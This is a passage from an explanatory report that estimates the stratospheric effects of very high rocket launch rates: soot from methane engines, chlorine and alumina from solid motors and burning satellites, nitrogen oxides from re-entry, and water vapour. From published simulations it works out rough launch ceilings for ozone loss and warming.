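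Both estimates leave out soot from the booster's return burns and from the roughly 1,400 t of propellant that the ship burns above 100 km. Soot emitted above 100 km falls into the mesosphere, because the engines expel it backward and it moves too slowly to orbit. If all of this high-altitude soot survived the fall, the soot per launch would more than double.

The Space Review takes the more hopeful view that new technology is already eliminating many of the sources of pollution that worry scientists. This may well be true per tonne of cargo. On the Starlink mission that Fischer and colleagues analysed, Falcon 9 left about 160 kg of soot for each tonne it carried, while the reference rocket would leave 35 kg at 5 g/kg. But at 1,000 launches a year, the reference rocket would lift about 50 times as much cargo as the world did in 2025, so it would leave about ten times as much soot in total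 as Falcon 9s would if they lifted all of 2025's cargo.

### A ceiling on launches

If launches continue at a steady rate, the soot aloft levels off when as much falls out each year as rockets add. The amount is then the yearly emissions multiplied by the average time aloft. Turning this around gives a limit on launches:

launches per year = tolerable soot aloft ÷ (soot per launch × years aloft)

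In the NASA simulations, about 20,000 t of rocket soot warmed parts of the stratosphere by 1 °C and reduced ozone by less than 1%. About 200,000 t warmed it by up to 5 °C and reduced ozone by 4%. Either amount could be chosen as the tolerable limit. The table is based on soot staying aloft for an average of 2.5 years.

| Emission index | Soot per launch | Launches a year for 20,000 t aloft | Launches a year for 200,000 t aloft |
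|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 g/kg | 0.1 t | 80,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 g/kg | 1 t | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| 5 g/kg | 5 t | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| 7.5 g/kg (NASA's assumption) | 7.5 t | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| 10 g/kg | 10 t | 800 | 8,000 |

At an emission index of 7.5 g/kg, the lower ceiling would allow about 160,000 t of cargo a year, just above the lowest reference rate. The ceilings would fall by more than a third if soot stayed up for four years, and by about half if the estimate scaled from NASA's rocket is right. Both effects are small compared with that of the emission index, whose range of possible values changes the ceilings a hundredfold.

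Whether some proposed projects are acceptable could depend on the index. Maintaining a million data-centre satellites would take 1,600 to 6,600 launches a year. At 7.5 g/kg, those launches would keep 30,000 to 124,000 t of soot aloft, well over the lower ceiling, but at 1 g/kg the amount would stay under it. If NASA's guess about methane is right, Starbase Louisiana alone, at its planned rate of 30 launches a day, would put as much soot in the stratosphere as in NASA's higher scenario.

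To keep soot at 20,000 t with a million launches a year, operators would need engines with a soot emission index of 0.008 g/kg, about a thousandth of what NASA assumed. Hydrogen engines would easily meet that because their fuel contains no carbon, though they emit more water vapour.

If launches doubled every year, the soot aloft at any time would be only a little over a third of what would eventually build up if launches then held steady at that rate. But the damage would fade if launches stopped, because about 63% of the soot would be gone in 2.5 years and 98% in ten.

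### 100,000 launches and the soot from a nuclear war

Nobody has simulated the soot from 100,000 methane launches a year. A simple linear extrapolation at 7.5 g/kg gives

100,000 × 7.5 t × 2.5 years ≈ 1.9 million t aloft

and 19 million t for a million launches. The yearly emissions at 100,000 launches would be 7.5 times the most that Maloney and colleagues simulated. So much soot would alter the winds that carry it away, and the true amount aloft could be quite different. The effects are even harder to extrapolate. In the NASA simulations, ten times as many launches put 11 times as much rocket soot in the air, but the peak warming grew only about fivefold and the ozone loss six- or sevenfold.

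The closest comparison for millions of tonnes of soot is research on nuclear war, in which smoke from burning cities would reach the stratosphere. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills, Toon and colleagues, 2014) simulated 5 million t of soot from a war between India and Pakistan. In the simulation, the soot caused the coldest average surface temperatures in 1,000 years and destroyed 20% to 50% of the ozone over populated areas. *Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India portend regional and global catastrophe* (Toon, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) considered larger weapons and found that 16 to 36 million t of soot would cool the surface by 2 to 5 °C.

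At NASA's emission index, 100,000 launches a year would keep nearly 40% as much soot aloft as the smaller war produced, and a million a year would keep an amount aloft within the range for the larger wars. Rockets would replenish their soot every year, while soot from a war would gradually clear. But war smoke would be dense enough to heat the surrounding air and rise with it, and Mills and colleagues found that it lasted nearly nine years on average. If rocket soot lasted that long, 100,000 launches a year would keep 6.5 million t aloft, more than the smaller war produced.

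Some scientists think the war studies exaggerate. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, simulated the fires in more detail and found that much less soot would reach the stratosphere, with little effect on climate. This disagreement matters less for rockets, because they carry their soot to the stratosphere themselves. How cleanly methane burns matters far more. If rockets emitted 0.1 g/kg of soot, 100,000 launches a year would keep 25,000 t aloft, only a little more than NASA's simulated rockets did at 1,000 launches a year.

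## Chlorine and alumina from solid boosters and burning satellites

A perfectly clean methane engine would end the soot problem, but spaceflight also threatens ozone through chlorine and alumina (aluminium oxide). Solid rocket motors release both, and satellites release alumina when they burn up. The reference rocket has no solid motors, but the satellites it carries would still burn up at the end of their lives.

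Many rockets use solid motors as boosters, including the one that launched NASA's Artemis II mission toward the Moon in April 2026, according to Eos. A solid motor is a casing packed with rubbery propellant. Powdered aluminium is the main fuel, and ammonium perchlorate, a salt that contains chlorine, supplies the oxygen. When the propellant burns, the chlorine leaves mostly as hydrogen chloride gas, and the aluminium as fine particles of alumina.

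### How chlorine destroys ozone

A free chlorine atom destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end of the cycle, so it acts as a catalyst. One atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a more stable compound. The cycle works best at about 40 km, where sunlight maintains a supply of single oxygen atoms.

Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is harmless at any given moment, because it is bound up in hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). These two gases hardly react with each other in clean air, but they react quickly on a solid surface:

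HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

Sunlight then splits the Cl₂ into two chlorine atoms. Over Antarctica, clouds that form in the extreme winter cold provide the surfaces, and the ozone hole opens when the sun returns in spring. Alumina also provides a surface where it is too warm for these clouds. The reaction does not use up the alumina, so a particle can keep activating chlorine until it falls out of the stratosphere.

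Some of the chlorine in a solid motor's exhaust needs no activation because it is already in the form of chlorine atoms and Cl₂. According to a formula in *Global 3D rocket launch and re-entry air pollutant and CO2 emissions* (Barker, Marais and McDowell, 2024), hydrogen chloride makes up 93% of the exhaust's chlorine near the ground but 31% at 40 km, and chlorine atoms and Cl₂ make up the rest.

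### Two estimates of the damage from solid motors

Revell, Bannister and colleagues (2025), in *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery*, simulated the year 2030 with the mix of rockets that flew in 2019. In one scenario, each of 17 sites launches a rocket every week, for a total of 884 launches a year. In the other, each site launches one every three days, for a total of 2,040. They ran each simulation for 35 years under the same conditions and discarded the first ten years.

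Average ozone between 60° north and 60° south fell by 0.17% in the lower scenario and 0.29% in the higher one. Chlorine caused much of the loss, and soot caused most of the rest. Since the ozone layer has been recovering by about 0.3% a decade, the higher scenario would cancel roughly ten years of recovery. The loss over Antarctica in spring was 3.9%.

Only the 0.29% ozone loss is clearly distinguishable from natural variation, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04% to 0.54%. The interval for the lower scenario includes a small gain in ozone. The Antarctic interval runs from a 9.4% loss to a 1.6% gain, so the true effect there could be large or close to zero.

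Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of rocket-emitted chlorine on stratospheric ozone*, simulated rocket chlorine emissions at 10, 52 and 120 times their 2019 level and left out all other exhaust. They made their model follow the real winds and temperatures of 1990 to 2012, which removes most of the random weather variation that can hide small differences.

| Exhaust simulated | Launches a year with the 2019 mix of rockets | Chlorine (t a year) | Near-global ozone loss |
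|---|---|---|---|
| All main products | 884 | 4,050 | 0.17% |
| All main products | 2,040 | 10,130 | 0.29% |
| Chlorine only (10 times 2019) | about 970 | 5,000 | 0.04% |
| Chlorine only (52 times 2019) | about 5,000 | 26,000 | 0.23% |

Ozone loss at 40 km increased linearly, by about 0.02% for each additional multiple of the 2019 emissions, up to 120 times. The losses were larger near the poles. With 52 times the 2019 chlorine, Antarctica lost 3 DU of ozone in October. The Arctic usually lost up to 2 DU in April, but more than 8 DU in a year as cold as 2011.

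Li and colleagues estimate that the amount of chlorine in Revell's higher scenario would cause a near-global ozone loss of 0.09%, less than a third of Revell's figure. Part of the gap comes from soot, which only Revell's model included. The models also differ in how much chlorine accumulates in the stratosphere. Emitting about 10,000 t a year raised stratospheric chlorine by around 0.2 parts per billion in Revell's model, while two and a half times as much produced a smaller rise in Li's. Li and colleagues suspect that the winds in their model clear the chlorine out sooner, or that the launch sites they assumed make a difference.

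The results conflict less than they appear to, because 0.09% lies within the confidence interval for Revell's higher scenario. Li's method is better at detecting a small chemical effect, but it can't show which model correctly estimates how long the chlorine stays.

### What happens without solid motors

Vliex and colleagues compared the propellants that rockets burned in 2022. The table gives the change in global average ozone, in thousandths of a Dobson unit, for each thousand tonnes of propellant burned in a year.

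| Propellant | Burned in 2022 (t) | Ozone change per 1,000 t |
|---|---|---|
| Solid | 5,500 | −2.7 |
| Liquid hydrogen and oxygen | 3,200 | −0.1 |
| Hydrazine-type fuels, which ignite on contact with the oxidiser | 9,600 | +0.04 |
| Kerosene and oxygen | 43,600 | +0.12 |

The small gains for kerosene and hydrazine are doubtful because the model did not let soot warm the air. The result for solid propellant is firmer, but it may be too low because the model left out reactions on alumina. Two older studies cited by Vliex and colleagues disagree about how much these reactions add to the ozone loss from solid motors. One found 79%, and a later one that better accounted for particle size found 7%.

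The solid motors look even worse per tonne of cargo, destroying 0.048 DU of ozone for each thousand tonnes of payload capacity. If rockets like these lifted the 150,000 t of the lowest reference rate, a linear extrapolation gives a loss of about 7 DU, or 2.4% of the world's ozone. That is slightly more than the 2% loss from regulated chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons.

Methane and oxygen contain no chlorine, so a fleet of reference rockets would avoid this damage at any launch rate. Operators are already moving away from solid motors for other reasons. According to Vliex and colleagues, the share of launches that used solid propellant fell from 29% in 2019 to 10.5% in 2022. Revell's scenarios keep the 2019 mix, so they probably overstate the chlorine from future launches. Chlorine would limit launches only if operators went back to solid motors.

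### Spacecraft metal in the stratosphere

Without solid motors, satellites would be the main source of alumina. Most of a satellite melts and vaporises as it re-enters the atmosphere. Aluminium makes up 15% to 40% of the mass of most satellites, according to AGU's *Satellite “megaconstellations” may jeopardize recovery of ozone hole*. The aluminium vapour is expected to react with oxygen and condense into very small alumina particles. These drift down from the mesosphere, mostly near the poles in winter, when the air there sinks into the stratosphere.

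In February and March 2023, a NASA research aircraft flew from Fairbanks, Alaska, through stratospheric air that had recently come down from higher altitudes. An instrument on board vaporised more than 500,000 particles one at a time with a laser, identified the elements in each, and found metal from spacecraft in some of them. *Metals from spacecraft reentry in stratospheric aerosol particles* (Murphy, Abou-Ghanem and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 10% of the larger sulphuric acid droplets in the stratosphere contain such metal, plus or minus 7 percentage points.

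Spacecraft are the only plausible source for some of these metals. The droplets contained niobium and hafnium in the same proportions as an alloy used in rocket nozzles. They also contained copper, lithium and lead, which are rare in meteoroids, the bits of rock and dust that constantly fall to Earth from space.

Re-entering spacecraft already release about 210 t of aluminium vapour a year, according to Murphy and colleagues, compared with about 20 t from meteoroids. *Space Sustainability* (2026) describes the two contributions as equal, which is closer to the truth if one counts all 130 t of aluminium in meteoroids, although most of it never vaporises.

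### Simulations of alumina from re-entry

The most detailed simulation of re-entry alumina comes from the scientists who earlier modelled kerosene soot. *Investigating the Potential Atmospheric Accumulation and Radiative Impact of the Coming Increase* (Maloney, Portmann and colleagues, 2025) assumes 10,000 t of alumina a year, an amount that about 60,000 satellites with five-year lives might produce by 2040. (NOAA's *Within 15 years, plummeting satellites could release enough aluminum to alter winds* (2025) equates this to one satellite burning up every day or two, but 60,000 satellites with five-year lives means 33 a day.)

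Between 20,000 and 40,000 t of alumina built up in the stratosphere outside the tropics. Temperatures changed by up to 1.5 °C in the mesosphere and in the stratosphere near the South Pole, and the winds that circle Antarctica weakened by 10%. Weaker winds let in warmer air, which should make the ozone hole smaller. But the model left out the reactions of chlorine on alumina, so it can't show whether ozone would increase or decrease overall.

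Revell and colleagues did include those reactions, though for alumina from rocket exhaust. In one simulation, 18,000 t a year caused no appreciable ozone loss, even with a reaction rate at the high end of what laboratory data allow. They also cite a geoengineering study which found that spreading 5 million t of alumina a year to reflect sunlight would reduce total ozone by 10%.

Particle size could change these results a great deal, because chlorine reacts on the surface:

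surface per kilogram = 3 ÷ (density × radius)

Revell's particles had a radius of 215 nanometres, which gives each tonne of alumina about 3.5 square kilometres of surface area. Particles a tenth of that size would have ten times as much surface area per tonne. Nobody has measured the size of the particles that form as a satellite burns up.

It is also unclear whether the alumina's surface is exposed. Murphy and colleagues found the aluminium inside droplets of sulphuric acid, and they do not know whether it is still in oxide form. An acid coating might prevent the reaction on alumina, but the stratosphere holds well under a million tonnes of sulphuric acid in volcanically quiet years, so if enough satellites burned up, there would be more alumina than acid to coat it.

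*The Atmospheric Impacts of Re-entry and Launch (AIRL)* (AIRL Working Group, 2026) proposes a programme to fill such gaps with research flights, balloons, small rockets and laboratory tests of burning spacecraft materials. The programme would cost €6–8 million over one to two years, roughly the lowest estimate of the cost of a single Starship launch.

### What goes up comes down about five years later

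Operators replace satellites as they wear out, so the mass that burns up each year depends on the size of the fleet:

mass burning up per year = mass in orbit ÷ satellite lifetime

If the launch rate holds steady, the satellite fleet grows until as much mass comes down each year as goes up. If satellites last five years, 10,000 launches a year would keep 7.5 million t in orbit, about 800 times the 9,180 t that *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026) gives for low orbit today. Up to 1.5 million t would then burn up every year. That amount would be lower if some of the cargo were propellant or left for the Moon.

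Meteoroids bring in about 28 t a day, or 10,000 t a year, according to Revell and colleagues, with an uncertainty of more than half in either direction. The next table compares this with the four reference rates. It assumes that satellites are 30% aluminium and that 90% of each one vaporises, the upper end of what Murphy and colleagues report. A tonne of aluminium makes 1.89 t of alumina, so each tonne of satellite leaves

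0.30 × 0.90 × 1.89 ≈ 0.51 t of alumina

| Launches a year | Satellites burning up (million t a year) | Multiple of the meteoroid influx | Alumina (million t a year) | Multiple of Maloney's 10,000 t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 15 | 0.08 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 150 | 0.8 | 77 |
| 100,000 | 15 | 1,500 | 8 | 770 |
| 1 million | 150 | 15,000 | 77 | 7,700 |

Even the lowest reference rate is well outside the range Maloney's group simulated, and their results can't be scaled up in proportion to launches. Doing so for 10,000 launches a year would give a temperature change of 115 °C, which is absurd. In denser clouds, particles collide more often, stick together and fall out sooner, so the amount of alumina aloft would grow more slowly than emissions.

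Each launch of the reference rocket would eventually leave about 77 t of alumina, ten times its soot at NASA's assumed emission rate. A ceiling follows in the same way as for soot:

launches per year = tolerable alumina per year ÷ 77 t

The 18,000 t of alumina that caused no appreciable ozone loss corresponds to only 240 launches a year, and the 5 million t that destroyed 10% of the ozone corresponds to 65,000. If ozone loss grows in proportion to alumina, 26,000 launches a year would destroy 4%, the same share that soot from 10,000 launches destroyed in the NASA simulations. These estimates are very rough because the geoengineering study released its alumina differently and re-entry may produce much smaller particles.

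Replacing the million data-centre satellites, at 1,600 to 6,600 launches a year, would leave 120,000 to 510,000 t of alumina a year, 12 to 50 times the amount in Maloney's scenario. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) points out that Musk's case for cheap computing in orbit leaves out the cost of such damage.

Rapid growth would at first hide how much alumina burning satellites would eventually release. If launches doubled every year and satellites lasted five years, the mass burning up would be only 1/32 of the mass going up. When launches reached 10,000 a year, satellites from only about 310 launches would burn up that year. Soot begins to clear as soon as launches stop, but the amount of alumina entering the air each year would keep rising for another five years, up to 32-fold, unless operators found an alternative to letting the satellites already in orbit burn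 up.

### Longer lives and higher orbits

Satellites that last ten years instead of five would halve the mass burning up each year, provided that operators keep the same number in orbit. If operators still launch 1.5 million t a year, longer lives only make the fleet larger and delay the burn-up. AI chips also go out of date quickly, so owners might want to replace a ten-year-old data-centre satellite even if it still worked.

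Air drag makes satellites orbiting below 600 km re-enter within five to ten years, but at 850 km this can take centuries. *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin* (2026) places SpaceX's million satellites between 686 and 1,002 km, so most would stay up for decades or longer if nobody steered them down.

Leaving dead satellites in orbit would replace air pollution with debris. According to *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit*, the long-term danger from debris is already greatest near 850 km, where drag is so weak that dead satellites and fragments persist. At 10,000 launches a year, abandoned satellites would add 1.5 million t annually, and fragments from one collision could cause others. Most of the metal would still fall into the atmosphere eventually.

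### Other materials

Builders could replace much of the aluminium with steel, titanium, magnesium or carbon fibre. That would reduce the alumina, but the substitutes would also end up in the atmosphere. *Space Sustainability* warns that titanium and magnesium oxides could affect cloud formation in ways that climate models do not capture, and that burning carbon fibre might leave soot. Even iron, silicon and magnesium, the main metals in meteoroid dust, would arrive in unnatural amounts at 150 times the normal influx.

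A change of materials would be easy to detect. Murphy and colleagues estimate that their instrument could pick up some new metals even if less than 100 kg a year burned up worldwide. But detecting a metal doesn't show its chemical effects, and a fast-growing industry could launch millions of tonnes of satellites before chemists had tested the new material.

### Bringing satellites back whole

Vliex and colleagues found that rocket stages made up 86% of the 4,900 t that re-entered in 2022. The reference rocket lands both stages for reuse, so only its cargo would burn up.

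Satellites are a harder problem because safety rules favour burning them up. NASA and the FAA both limit the risk of a casualty to 1 in 10,000 for each re-entry, and designers often meet this limit by making satellites that leave nothing to hit the ground. *Space Sustainability* cites research showing that these designs can put more material into the atmosphere.

Satellites could instead have heat shields and fall into the ocean intact. At 10,000 launches a year, with satellites of about 1.35 t like SpaceX's lighter data-centre design, more than a million would come down annually. If each only just met the NASA rule, they would cause about 110 casualties a year. Operators could reduce that number by steering the satellites to an empty part of the South Pacific, where 3,000 a day would accumulate on the seabed.

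The cleanest option is to carry old satellites home in the ships that deliver new ones, since those ships otherwise return empty. The extra weight would cost payload. In the round numbers used earlier for a rocket like Starship, a 100 t ship needs 30 t of propellant to land. If landing propellant grows in proportion to the weight that lands, a ship that carries the same cargo up and down could take

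cargo = 150 − 0.3 × cargo, so cargo ≈ 115 t

That is 23% less than the reference payload. Lifting 1.5 million t would then take 13,000 launches instead of 10,000, with 30% more soot. The ship would also weigh more than twice as much on re-entry, so it would need a better heat shield and would produce more nitrogen oxides.

Collecting the satellites is a separate problem. Those that share an orbit could gather at a meeting point, where a ship could pick them up and drop off their replacements. But SpaceX's AI-1 design has 600 square metres of solar panels, which would have to fold up again after years in space. A satellite that has lost power can't fold its panels or travel to the meeting point.

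To stay within the 18,000 t of alumina that caused no appreciable ozone loss, operators launching 10,000 times a year would have to bring back nearly 98% of their satellites by mass rather than let them burn up. At a million launches a year, they would have to bring back all but about 1/4,000 of the mass.

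## 100,000 hydrogen-fuelled flights a year: nitrogen oxides and water in the upper air

The exhaust of a rocket that burns hydrogen with pure oxygen is almost all water vapour, with some unburned hydrogen and no soot, chlorine or alumina. Switching to hydrogen would therefore remove the soot limit, but returning ships would still heat the air until it forms nitrogen oxides (NOx), which destroy ozone, and the exhaust would add water to air that is naturally very dry.

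*Global atmospheric response to emissions from a proposed reusable space launch system* (Larson, Portmann and colleagues, 2017) simulated both effects for Skylon, a reusable spaceplane designed by the British company Reaction Engines. The company collapsed in 2024 without building one, but the study is still a useful guide to how a very large hydrogen-fuelled fleet would affect the atmosphere.

### Up to a million Skylon flights

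Skylon would have burned hydrogen with air up to 28.5 km, and then with liquid oxygen up to 80 km. Its supporters wanted it to launch 3,000 one-gigawatt solar power stations, which would have taken at least 10,000 flights a year for ten years.

Larson and colleagues estimated that each flight would release 600 t of water vapour, 400 t of it above 17 km. It would also produce 1.4 t of NOx on the way up and about 9.9 t on the way down. They simulated the atmosphere with WACCM, a three-dimensional model that reaches 140 km, and NOCAR, a simpler two-dimensional model that needs less computing power.

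The table adds the cargo these flights would carry at 15 t each, roughly Skylon's planned payload.

| Flights a year | Cargo (million t) | Ozone loss, global average | Radiative forcing (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.2 DU | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 1.5 | 1.4–1.5 DU | about 0.03 |
| 300,000 | 4.5 | 3.5–3.9 DU | 0.09 |
| 1 million | 15 | 11 DU | 0.28 |

At 100,000 flights a year, ozone falls by about 0.5% globally and by more than 2% in the polar regions. NOx causes about three-quarters of the global loss. The radiative forcing at this rate is too small to distinguish from natural variation, so Larson and colleagues estimated it by scaling down the results from the two higher flight rates.

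Hydrogen-fuelled flights destroy far less ozone per tonne of cargo than sooty methane rockets. A million Skylon flights would lift nearly 20 times as much cargo as the 10,000 methane rocket launches in the NASA soot simulations, yet destroy slightly less ozone.

In their newer comparison of propellants, Vliex and colleagues also found that hydrogen exhaust itself does little harm to ozone. In Larson's model the extra water vapour warms the planet, but Vliex and colleagues found that water from rockets slightly cools it, most strongly when high clouds form over Antarctica in winter. Their results also suggest that NOx from re-entry may be much more harmful than Larson and colleagues thought.

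### How re-entry turns air into nitrogen oxides

A ship returning from orbit loses nearly all of its kinetic energy, about 30 megajoules per kilogram, to the air. The shock wave in front of the ship heats the air to thousands of degrees. Above about 1,800 K (1,500 °C), some oxygen molecules split, and the loose atoms attack nitrogen:

O + N₂ → NO + N

N + O₂ → NO + O

The second reaction releases another oxygen atom, so the process continues until the air cools. The air cools so quickly that much of the nitric oxide (NO) has no time to turn back into nitrogen and oxygen.

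The nitrogen and oxygen that form NOx come from the air, so neither the fuel nor the ship's material makes much difference. *How much did SpaceX's Starship Flight 7 explosion pollute the atmosphere?* notes that Starship's upper stage is stainless steel. It would therefore release little alumina even if it burned up, but it would still produce NOx.

Making a kilogram of nitric oxide takes about 3 megajoules, a tenth of the energy that each kilogram of a returning ship carries, so energy does not rule out large amounts. The usual estimate is that a reusable vehicle produces 17.5% of its mass in nitric oxide during re-entry, plus or minus 5.3 percentage points. This comes from a 1980 calculation for the Space Shuttle. A 1976 estimate by one of the same researchers was 4.5% to 9%. NASA still lists gas production during re-entry among the processes that scientists need to model and observe better.

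Boosters matter much less because they return more slowly. *Progress and Bottlenecks in Large-Scale Commercial Space Transportation Systems* gives a top speed of about Mach 10 for a returning first stage, with about three minutes of intense heating. A stage returning from orbit reaches Mach 25 and undergoes at least ten minutes of stronger heating. *Global 3D rocket launch and re-entry air pollutant and CO2 emissions* puts the re-entry speed of Falcon 9's booster at only about 2 km/s, so the Shuttle's 17.5% is probably too high for it.

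The upper stage of a fully reusable rocket re-enters on every flight, carrying a heat shield and landing propellant. In the round numbers used earlier, the reference ship re-enters with a mass of 100 t plus 30 t of landing propellant for every 150 t of cargo. Falcon 9 discards an upper stage of about 4 t for some 17 t of cargo. Most discarded stages also fall back eventually, and they may make more NOx per kilogram because they burn up. Estimates of the NOx produced by discarded objects range from 40% to 100% of the objects' mass. Per tonne of cargo, that gives 0.09 to 0.24 t of NOx for Falcon 9, compared with 0.15 t for the reference ship. Reuse therefore may not increase NOx per tonne of cargo, but it makes many more flights affordable.

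### The fleet of 2019

Older studies of rockets and ozone focused on chlorine from solid motors. Ryan, Marais and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Rocket Launch and Space Debris Air Pollutant Emissions*, simulated re-entries as well as launches. They started with the 103 launches of 2019 and had launches and re-entries grow by 5.6% a year for a decade. They assumed that re-entering objects produce NOx equal to 17.5% of their mass if they are reusable and 100% if they are discarded.

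By the end of the decade, rockets had destroyed only 0.01% of the world's stratospheric ozone, about 1/200 of the loss from regulated chemicals. NOx, mostly from re-entry, caused 51% of the loss from rockets, and chlorine caused 49%. Ozone fell most, by 0.15%, at an altitude of about 40 km over the Arctic in spring. That would offset about a tenth of the recovery achieved there in a decade by the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals.

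Ryan and colleagues could find locations for only 185 of the 351 objects that re-entered in 2019. Including the rest would roughly double the ozone loss from re-entry. Some later studies left out NOx from re-entry. Revell and colleagues did so because they lacked data, so their estimates of ozone loss are probably too low.

Tsigaridis and colleagues included re-entry NOx in the NASA simulations, but their model stops at about 65 km, just below the altitude where re-entry makes the most NOx (about 68 km).

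### How much survives the fall to the ozone layer

In the stratosphere, nitric oxide destroys ozone in a catalytic cycle like chlorine's:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

But the gas has to get there first. In the mesosphere, strong ultraviolet light can destroy it:

NO + sunlight → N + O

N + NO → N₂ + O

Each time this happens, two molecules of nitric oxide disappear. The gas survives best in the polar night, when there is no sunlight and the air sinks. Satellites have observed nitric oxide made by auroras sinking into the stratosphere under these conditions.

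Larson's simulations allow a rough estimate of how much re-entry NOx is destroyed before it sinks to the ozone layer. At 100,000 flights a year, the ascents release 140,000 t of NOx and destroy 0.5 DU of ozone in both models, or 3.6 DU per million tonnes. Re-entry releases 990,000 t at greater heights but destroys only 0.7 DU in NOCAR and 0.1 DU in WACCM. Per tonne, re-entry NOx therefore destroys between a fifth and a thirty-fifth as much ozone as the ascents do. If this difference is entirely due to sunlight destroying the gas on its way down, 80% to 97% of the re-entry NOx is lost.

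The higher figure is doubtful. In WACCM, the separate ozone losses from ascent and re-entry add up to 0.6 DU, but simulating both together gives 1.4 DU. Natural variation in the model must be large enough to hide much of re-entry's effect.

Studies of today's much smaller fleet found far more ozone loss per tonne:

| Study | Main height of release | NOx from re-entry (t a year) | Ozone loss (DU) | Loss per million tonnes (DU) |
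|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larson and colleagues, WACCM | around 68 km | 990,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Larson and colleagues, NOCAR | around 68 km | 990,000 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ryan and colleagues | 60–80 km | about 2,000–3,200 | 0.017 | 5–9 |
| Vliex and colleagues | mostly 40–60 km | 2,900 | 0.075 | 26 |

Release height explains part of the disagreement, because NOx released at 50 km is already close to the ozone layer. Ryan's and Vliex's models also stop at about 80 km, and the version Ryan and colleagues used has only simplified chemistry in the mesosphere, so it may overestimate how much NOx survives. WACCM calculates the chemistry at these heights in more detail.

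Another problem with Vliex's result is that the figure per tonne could be several times too high. In the two-year simulation, the stratosphere gained 12,200 t of NOx from re-entry, but emissions over that time would have supplied only 5,800 t. Reporting the gas as nitrogen dioxide instead of the lighter nitric oxide would explain only part of this gap.

### Nitrogen oxides from the reference rocket

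No published study gives the NOx from a large Starship fleet, so the following figures are a new and rough estimate. The basic sum is

NOx per year = re-entering mass × fraction converted × launches per year

The ship produces about 23 t of nitrogen oxides per launch (130 t × 0.175), or 16 to 30 t given the Shuttle calculation's margin of error. The satellites add more when they burn up at the end of their lives. 150 t of satellites would produce 60 t at the 40% that *Global 3D rocket launch and re-entry air pollutant and CO2 emissions* uses for discarded objects, or 150 t at the 100% that both Ryan and colleagues and Vliex and colleagues assume.

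Nitrous oxide, which comes mainly from soils, oceans and fertiliser, is the major source of NOx in the stratosphere, according to Li and colleagues. Common estimates put this natural supply at about 1.4 million t a year, counted as nitric oxide. The table compares it with the reference rocket's NOx once as many satellites come down each year as go up.

| Launches a year | NOx from ships (t) | NOx from ships and satellites (t) | Total compared with natural supply | Total if 80% is destroyed on the way down |
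|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 83,000 | 6% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 230,000 | 830,000 | 60% | 12% |
| 100,000 | 2.3 million | 8.3 million | 6 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 million | 23 million | 83 million | 60 times | 12 times |

Meteors also make NOx, but much less of it. Ryan and colleagues estimate that they make 2,000 to 40,000 t a year. Barker, Marais and McDowell calculate that re-entering spacecraft made about 4,200 t in 2022, a third as much as meteors. At 1,000 launches a year, the ships alone would make more NOx than meteors do by most of these estimates.

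With NOCAR's figure for ozone loss per tonne of NOx, 10,000 launches a year would destroy 0.6 DU, or 0.2% of the world's ozone. With Vliex's figure, they would destroy 21 DU, or 7%, more than the soot did in the NASA simulations. The loss would reach 4% at about 210,000 launches a year with NOCAR's figure and 5,800 with Vliex's. The effect of NOx per tonne is therefore nearly as important an unknown as the soot from methane engines, and changing the fuel does not affect it.

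Carrying old satellites home intact would prevent nearly all of their alumina emissions but would reduce NOx by much less. A ship that takes 115 t of satellites up and brings another 115 t down would weigh about 280 t at re-entry, including landing propellant, and produce 49 t of NOx. That is about a quarter less NOx per tonne of cargo delivered than if the old satellites burned up.

A ship with a large surface area for its weight might do better because it would slow down higher up, where heating the thinner air makes less NOx and sunlight would have longer to destroy the gas. But a larger surface needs more heat shield, which adds weight.

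### Water where the air is almost dry

At 100,000 Skylon flights a year, stratospheric water vapour rises by about 10% in Larson's simulations. A simple estimate comes close to this. The flights release 40 million t of water a year above 17 km, and it stays there for about three years, so

40 million t × 3 years ÷ 1.5 billion t already there = 8%

Water in the mesosphere doubles because all the air above 50 km contains only about 15 million t of water to begin with. Clouds in the polar lower stratosphere and near the top of the mesosphere increase by up to 20%. The higher clouds, at about 80 km, are noctilucent clouds, which shine after sunset in summer. Summer launches at high latitudes add to them most, because winter winds carry the water away from where the clouds form.

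The extra water also cools the stratosphere, by up to 1 °C below 45 km and by 1 to 3 °C above that height. Cooling slows some of the reactions that destroy ozone, but the water forms hydroxyl, which destroys ozone. These effects partly cancel, and water alone causes a net loss of ozone in one of Larson's two models and a net gain in the other.

Methane rockets also add water. Each launch burns 1,030 t of methane, which makes 2,300 t of water, and the reference rocket burns about two-thirds of its propellant above 19.5 km. About 26,000 launches a year would put as much water above the lower atmosphere as 100,000 Skylon flights. A larger share of the rockets' water than of Skylon's would enter the mesosphere and the air above it, where Starship burns nearly half its propellant. At 10,000 launches a year, the engines would release about 11 million t of water a year above 50 km, nearly as much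 as the air there now holds.

Hydrogen makes about twice as much water per kilogram of propellant as methane, but its exhaust leaves the engine faster, so the rocket needs less propellant. Hydrogen produces about a third more water for the same mass delivered to orbit, by an estimate from the rocket equation that doesn't count its heavier tanks. Liquid hydrogen is a sixth as dense as liquid methane and boils at −253 °C, so it needs large, well-insulated tanks, which make it better suited to upper stages than to boosters.

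The damage from water and NOx would be temporary. Larson and colleagues expect the air to recover within a few years after flights stop.

### Starship's wake in the ionosphere

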